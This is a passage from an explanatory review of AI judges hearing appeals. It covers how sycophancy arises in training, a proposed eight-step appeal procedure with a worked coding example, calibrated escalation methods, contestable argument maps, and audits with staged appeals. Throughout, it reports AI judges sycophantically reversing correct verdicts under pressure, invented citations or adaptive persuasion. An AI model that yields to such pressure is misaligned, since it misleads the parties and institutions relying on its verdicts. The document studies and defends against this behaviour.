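| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The models that had only learned to predict text gave way most. Agreement with users' opinions, however, rose from about 72% at the start to over 90% in all three final versions (50% would be neutral). Much of that rise came before preference training, but in OLMo 3 the largest increase came afterwards, during training on tasks whose answers a program could check.

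Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all instruction datasets. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour.

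Preferences may still be part of the cause. In all three families' preference data, the preferred responses scored higher on this pattern than the rejected ones. Much of the instruction data also came from leading commercial models that had gone through preference training, so the open models may have learned the pattern from them at the earlier, instruction-tuning stage.

An AI judge built from a chat model therefore probably inherits the tendency whichever version its developers start from. They may not have to retrain it from the beginning, since balanced preference training changed finished models a great deal in the experiments above, whatever the origin of their behavior. But the study counted only changes from right to wrong, so it can't show at which stage a model starts accepting good corrections.

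### Data for training an evaluator

None of these studies trained an evaluator on real appeals, or on rebuttals that someone had sorted into sound and unsound, so we don't know whether the gains would carry over to judging. There is some evidence that they carry over between subjects. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used only trivia for training, then had a large and a small Llama model discuss commonsense questions. Without the training, the pair's final accuracy was 78.5% when the small model spoke first and 73.2% when the large one did. When the large model had the balanced training, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%. But answers to trivia and commonsense questions are short and plainly right or wrong, unlike most essays and complaints.

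As described earlier, records of real appeals don't show whether the reviewer was right, and they contain few challenges to verdicts that were too generous. A judge trained on them could learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

Researchers could instead stage appeals against verdicts already known to be right or wrong, as in the balanced experiments, and have experts label the arguments as well as the outcomes. They would need to make sound and unsound appeals similar in style, because if the sound ones were longer or better organised, a judge could learn to reward length and headings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI evaluators preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and investigated how such biases arise from features of the training data.

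Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using FIGS as a training signal, though using an existing test would be easier. A model trained to satisfy their automated judge would learn that judge's interpretation of the ten rules, including its mistakes, and the test could no longer reveal those mistakes.

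## Procedures for hearing an appeal

People who study AI judges disagree about whether a party should be able to argue with a verdict. Some would restrict conversation with the judge after it has ruled. Others hold that a decision nobody can contest is illegitimate and leaves its errors in place.

### Whether to hear appeals at all

In many of the experiments above, the judge was already more accurate than its break-even level, so hearing challenges made it less accurate. Challenges can also harm parties who never complained. Dutta and Moharir turned their judges' verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, and six of the eight entries changed position after the main round of challenges. In their control, the overall ranking of the six named chatbots did not change. Persistent parties, and those with a good AI assistant, would gain most from a system that hears challenges. An institution that refuses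 appeals can still look for errors by re-marking a random sample or running a second judge on every case. These checks treat all parties alike and give them no chance to practise persuading the judge.

The case for letting people contest decisions is that they can supply facts a second judge couldn't find in the file, such as a loan applicant's new salary when the bank's records show the old one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that hearing such evidence could be costly and burdensome, but reply that a right to contest means little without it, and that an institution that can't support such challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Abiri's argument from legitimacy supports hearings even where they don't improve accuracy.

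Most of the evidence for restriction comes from conversations, though, and an appeal doesn't have to be a conversation. Dutta and Moharir suggest constraining what happens after a verdict, but they don't want judges that never revise. Both sides could probably accept a procedure that let a party submit facts but kept it from pressuring the judge. Refusing appeals does little harm in a benchmark that compares chatbots on fixed answers, since the chatbots have no private facts to add, but it would do a great deal of harm in a benefits office, where applicants may have such facts.

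Telling the judge to stand firm is not enough, because it can also make the judge less responsive to legitimate corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted a suggested answer when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's answers and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow either the user or the better source, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 in the leading models). In open models, disabling a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also reduced responsiveness to corrections from reliable sources. A procedure therefore has to change what reaches the judge, as well as how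 firmly the judge responds.

### Eight steps and the evidence for each

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole. Most of the evidence for its parts comes from models defending their own answers rather than from judges hearing appeals.

1. The party names a specific error or supplies new evidence. *Untested with AI judges.* Courts and exam boards have rules like this, but their records don't show how many good appeals the rules exclude. The step keeps bare insistence away from the judge.

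2. A separate model restates the appeal without its tone, the party's identity or the stakes. *Partly tested.* Shapira and colleagues found that the same false claim moved models far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. But nobody seems to have tested the rewriting itself, and in Hu and Qu's experiment wrong answers with no stated source still displaced two-thirds of correct ones. Removing an expert's name also discards some real information. That loss is acceptable when the judge can't confirm who the expert is or how many experts the party asked. The party should see the restatement and have one chance to correct it.

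3. The judge checks every factual claim that a tool can settle. *Partly tested.* Verified quotations made judges more accurate in the debate experiments. The judge must run the tool itself, because Shapira and colleagues found that a user's mere report of a tool's result moved most models nearly as much as the result did. The judge should also check the claims in the original verdict.

4. An opponent answers the appeal, and may agree with it. *Tested, but not on appeals.* Opponents helped when the judge checked what they said, and helped little or not at all in several other cases.

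5. A fresh judge reads the original reasons and the appeal side by side, in random order, without knowing which is which. *Tested on multiple-choice answers.* This format reduced false reversals more than true ones. Privacy alone doesn't seem to help. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and the user's false claim influenced them about as much as before.

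6. The fresh judge states the error in the original verdict before it may change that verdict. *Untested.* Dutta and Moharir propose this. Their judges readily wrote new justifications after a reversal, so a judge could probably invent an error too. A program or another model should confirm that the error exists.

7. The party gets one appeal and one reply to the opponent. *Partly tested.* In the Meta study, an adaptive persuader changed many more verdicts in ten rounds than in one. Some judges may need this limit less than others. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recorded the turn at which models gave way to repeated disagreement, and models trained to reason held out longest. None of these experiments compared an appeal system's accuracy with and without a limit.

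8. Cases that split the judges go to a person. *Partly tested.* Disagreement among judges helps to identify fragile verdicts, but the experiments stop before anyone reviews the cases.

### One coding answer and four appeals

A student must write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. The student's code calls the built-in `max` with the setting `default=0`. The AI judge fails it on the grounds that `max` crashes on an empty list. It normally does, but this setting makes it return 0 instead, so the verdict is wrong.

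Suppose the student could appeal in any of four ways. She could send a test that calls her function with an empty list. She could explain that `max` accepts a default value, but cite a documentation page that does not exist. She could say only that a senior engineer has approved her answer. Or she could send a paragraph of insults containing one useful remark, that the judge should look at the default.

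| Step | Runnable test | Invented citation | Expert claim | Rude but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named error or new evidence | Passes | Passes, because it names the setting | Stops here | Passes if the filter notices the remark |
| Restatement | Changes little | Keeps the claim and the citation | | Removes the insults and should keep the remark |
| Tool check | The function returns 0 | The page is missing, but the function returns 0 | | The function returns 0 |
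| Opponent | Tries other lists, finds no fault and agrees | Same | | Same |
| Fresh judge names the error | The first judge overlooked the setting | Same | | Same |
| Limit on rounds | No reply needed | No reply needed | | No reply needed |
| Split cases to people | No split | No split | | No split |
| Result | Verdict reversed | Verdict reversed, with any penalty for the citation decided separately | Wrong verdict stands | Verdict reversed, unless an early step loses the remark |

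The student with the invented citation wins her appeal because her claim was true and the judge could test it without the citation. The student who relies on the expert loses, although her answer is just as good. The institution could prevent this by testing the judge's claim that the function crashes on an empty list whenever anyone objects. Her objection would then trigger a check without counting as a reason to reverse the decision, as in Huang and Grote's distinction between the two standards. A party would gain nothing by asking repeatedly, since the test gives the same result each time.

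The rude appeal is the one whose good reason the procedure might lose, because a model that removes hostility could easily remove the remark about the default too. The restatement would then contain only the student's belief that she is right, and the appeal would fail for the same reason as the expert claim. Letting her correct the restatement would help, but an angry student may not bother. A person could also read a random sample of rejected appeals to see how often this happens.

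If the student had left out the setting, the test would have crashed and all four appeals should have failed. The procedure works well here because running the function settles the dispute. If the judge had failed the student's answer for unclear style, there would have been nothing to run, and the outcome would have depended on the opponent, the fresh judge and perhaps a person.

### When a judge should pass the case on

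The last step needs a rule for which cases a judge may settle. One approach starts with a few hundred cases whose right answers are known. The judge decides each case, and the institution records how uncertain the judge was. The institution then sets a cutoff at the highest level of uncertainty that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, such as 10%. In later cases, a judge whose uncertainty is above the cutoff abstains or passes the case to a stronger judge.

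In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a chain of this kind, which starts with a cheap model and uses a stronger one only when the first model's confidence is too low. They measured confidence by having each model imitate several human annotators and checking how much the imitations agreed. On comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the chain decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4, with a cutoff that assumed its confidence was accurate, decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

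*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a judge compare two responses in both orders and averages the results, so a preference that depends on the order counts as doubt. To choose a cutoff for accepting verdicts under a 10% error limit, it adds 0.1 for each correct verdict accepted in the calibration cases and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one. The total must be at least 1, so a cutoff that accepts 100 verdicts can include nine wrong ones (9.1 − 8.1 = 1) but not ten. The extra margin allows for the next case being an error.

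*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which an unsure judge searches the web, decides again, and abstains only if it is still unsure. On one set of factual questions, with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of cases that one small judge could settle from 7% to 82%. In 14–29% of cases, though, the search results made judges less certain.

The next table shows how many cases the judges settled when the limit was 10%. The ranges cover the different judges in each study.

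| Method and task | Settled by the judge | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate*, summaries | 56% | 44% |
| *SCOPE*, chatbot responses (MT-Bench) | 25–54% | 46–75% |
| *SCOPE*, mixed preferences (RewardBench) | 59–98% | 2–41% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, TriviaQA questions | 32–78% | 22–68% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, HotpotQA questions | 2–30% | 70–98% |

On the harder tasks, people would have to decide most cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, "human review" only means leaving a case out, so the results don't show how well people would decide those cases. Most of these judges are small models from before 2026, and a stronger one would probably decide more cases without human help.

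Other methods suit verdicts with more than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a method that produces a shortlist very likely to contain the response people prefer, then picks one only if the choice passes a further test. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines several judges to give a range for a numerical score, which could help with appeals over marks. If the range runs from 55 to 70, a student who received 62 and argues for 66 has shown a difference of opinion, not an error.

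These guarantees depend on later cases resembling the calibration cases, but appealed cases won't. Suppose a judge has a 10% error limit and gets exactly 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts wrong. If 80% of wronged parties appeal but only 10% of the others do, there will be 80 appeals against wrong verdicts and 90 against correct ones. Almost half of the appealed verdicts will be wrong, even though the judge met its limit. *SCOPE* also warns that strategic behaviour by models may weaken the guarantee, and an appeal gives a party a chance to make the judge confident in a wrong verdict. An institution should therefore calibrate the fresh judge on appeals, including hostile ones, and repeat the calibration as parties learn how to influence it.

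### Systems that let people edit the reasons

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat program designed from the start to let users contest its answers. Beside each answer, the program shows an argument map, with boxes for claims and lines for how they support or attack one another. Several AI judges vote on each map, and the model repairs any map that fails. In two of the four kinds of map, the user can change a claim's strength, add an argument or remove one, and the program recalculates the conclusion at once. When the user submits the edits, the model must either adopt them or justify keeping its own map.

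In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper this month. Two of three judges reject the first argument map because its supporting points are not connected to the claim. In the repaired map, the case for accepting is rated 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated her free time, so she raises the strength of that point from 0.60 to 0.90, and the rating rises to 52%. She submits the change with a note. The model adopts the change and drops an objection that the note resolves, and the final rating is 63%.

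The model had good reason to believe the user, since she knows her own schedule and wants good advice. But a student who raised the strength of "my proof is complete" from 0.60 to 0.90 would only be repeating the claim more forcefully, without giving evidence for it. An evaluator that uses argument maps like these should let the party being judged add claims and evidence, but it should set the strengths itself.

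Nowak and colleagues tested the maps with two models on three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with a worst drop of about five percentage points. They have not tested whether contesting a map improves the answer, or compared the AI judges' votes with human ratings. A map shows only the reasoning a model states, which may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

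A correction in *Glassbox* affects one conversation. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduces ArgEval, a system in which a correction can carry over to later cases. A language model reads official guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each possible decision. It gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and states when the argument applies. For a new case, the system drops the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score from the rest.

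In the simplest version, the score starts at 0.5. The combined strength of each side is 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) over its arguments, and the score moves towards the stronger side by half the gap between them. In an invented example, four arguments for a treatment each have strength 0.4 and two against it each have strength 0.5. The combined strengths are 0.87 and 0.75, so the score is 0.56, which favours the treatment. If a doctor lowers each supporting argument to 0.35 and raises each opposing one to 0.7, the combined strengths become 0.82 and 0.91, and the score falls to 0.46. The new strengths then apply to every later patient whose case meets the arguments' conditions.

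Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They created 360 fictional patients and labelled nine treatments for each, using rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They then took a version of the system with middling performance and corrected two faults in its advice for one patient. They adjusted the arguments about a course of radiotherapy, much as in the example above, and clarified two definitions so that the system would identify when surgery was unsuitable. The share of the 3,240 recommendations that matched the labels rose from 80% to 88%. The underlying language model did about as well when it was given the guidelines and scored each treatment directly.

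The researchers made these corrections themselves and knew the right answers, so the result shows what a good correction can do but not how often users would make one. If one successful appeal changes the rules for everyone, a bad correction would spread in the same way and could make many later verdicts wrong. A party with many cases would then have more to gain from winning an appeal. An institution should test such a change on past cases with known answers before adopting it, but could still correct the individual verdict immediately.

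### Auditing a judge with matched appeals

An institution can also audit a judge with staged appeals, like those suggested for training, to measure how often it reverses wrong verdicts and how often it reverses correct ones. In half of the cases, the verdict is wrong and a sound appeal points to the real mistake. In the other half, the verdict is correct and an unsound appeal of similar length, tone and structure points to a mistake that isn't there. Some of the sound appeals should be rude, and some of the unsound ones should cite convincing but false evidence.

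Those two groups can't show why the judge reverses a verdict, because models are more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, even when given no argument. The audit therefore also needs unsound appeals against wrong verdicts, as the invented results below illustrate.

| | Wrong verdicts overturned, sound appeal | Wrong verdicts overturned, unsound appeal | Correct verdicts overturned, unsound appeal |
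|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Judge B | 70% | 20% | 15% |

Both judges have a true reversal rate of 70% when the appeal is sound. Judge A reverses almost as often when the argument is bad, so it is responding mainly to its own doubts, while Judge B responds to the argument. Judge B also has a lower false reversal rate, which gives it a break-even accuracy of 82%, compared with 70% for Judge A. Sending a neutral request to reconsider after both right and wrong verdicts would show how many reversals need no argument.

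Some reversals are mistaken but reasonable, because a party may honestly present good evidence that happens to mislead, such as a passing test that misses a rare bug. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. An audit can record both, using the outcome to calculate reversal rates and the quality of the support to determine whether the judge or the evidence was at fault. The rule against yielding to pressure that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote for their automated judge could help auditors label the quality of the support.

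If a language model assigns these labels, its mistakes will distort the results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with a similar problem by estimating an AI judge's error rates on a small set with trusted labels and allowing for them in a statistical test. As an example of the basic correction, suppose the labelling model flags 90% of the reversals made without new reasons and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 26% of all reversals, the true share made without new reasons is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

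An audit of a very accurate judge has to be large. In the earlier example, where 95% of challenged verdicts are correct and the judge corrects 90% of its errors, hearing appeals helps only if the false reversal rate is below about 4.7%. Five false reversals in an audit of 100 correct verdicts would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the institution still wouldn't know whether hearing appeals helps. With 30 false reversals in 1,000 correct verdicts, the range would be about 2% to 4.3%, and the institution could be fairly confident that hearing appeals helps.

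The audit should send each staged appeal through the whole procedure and record which step, if any, rejects it. A low false reversal rate could come from a good judge or from a filter that rejects nearly everything, and counting the sound appeals rejected at each step would show which. Repeating the audit without one step would show whether that step is worth keeping.
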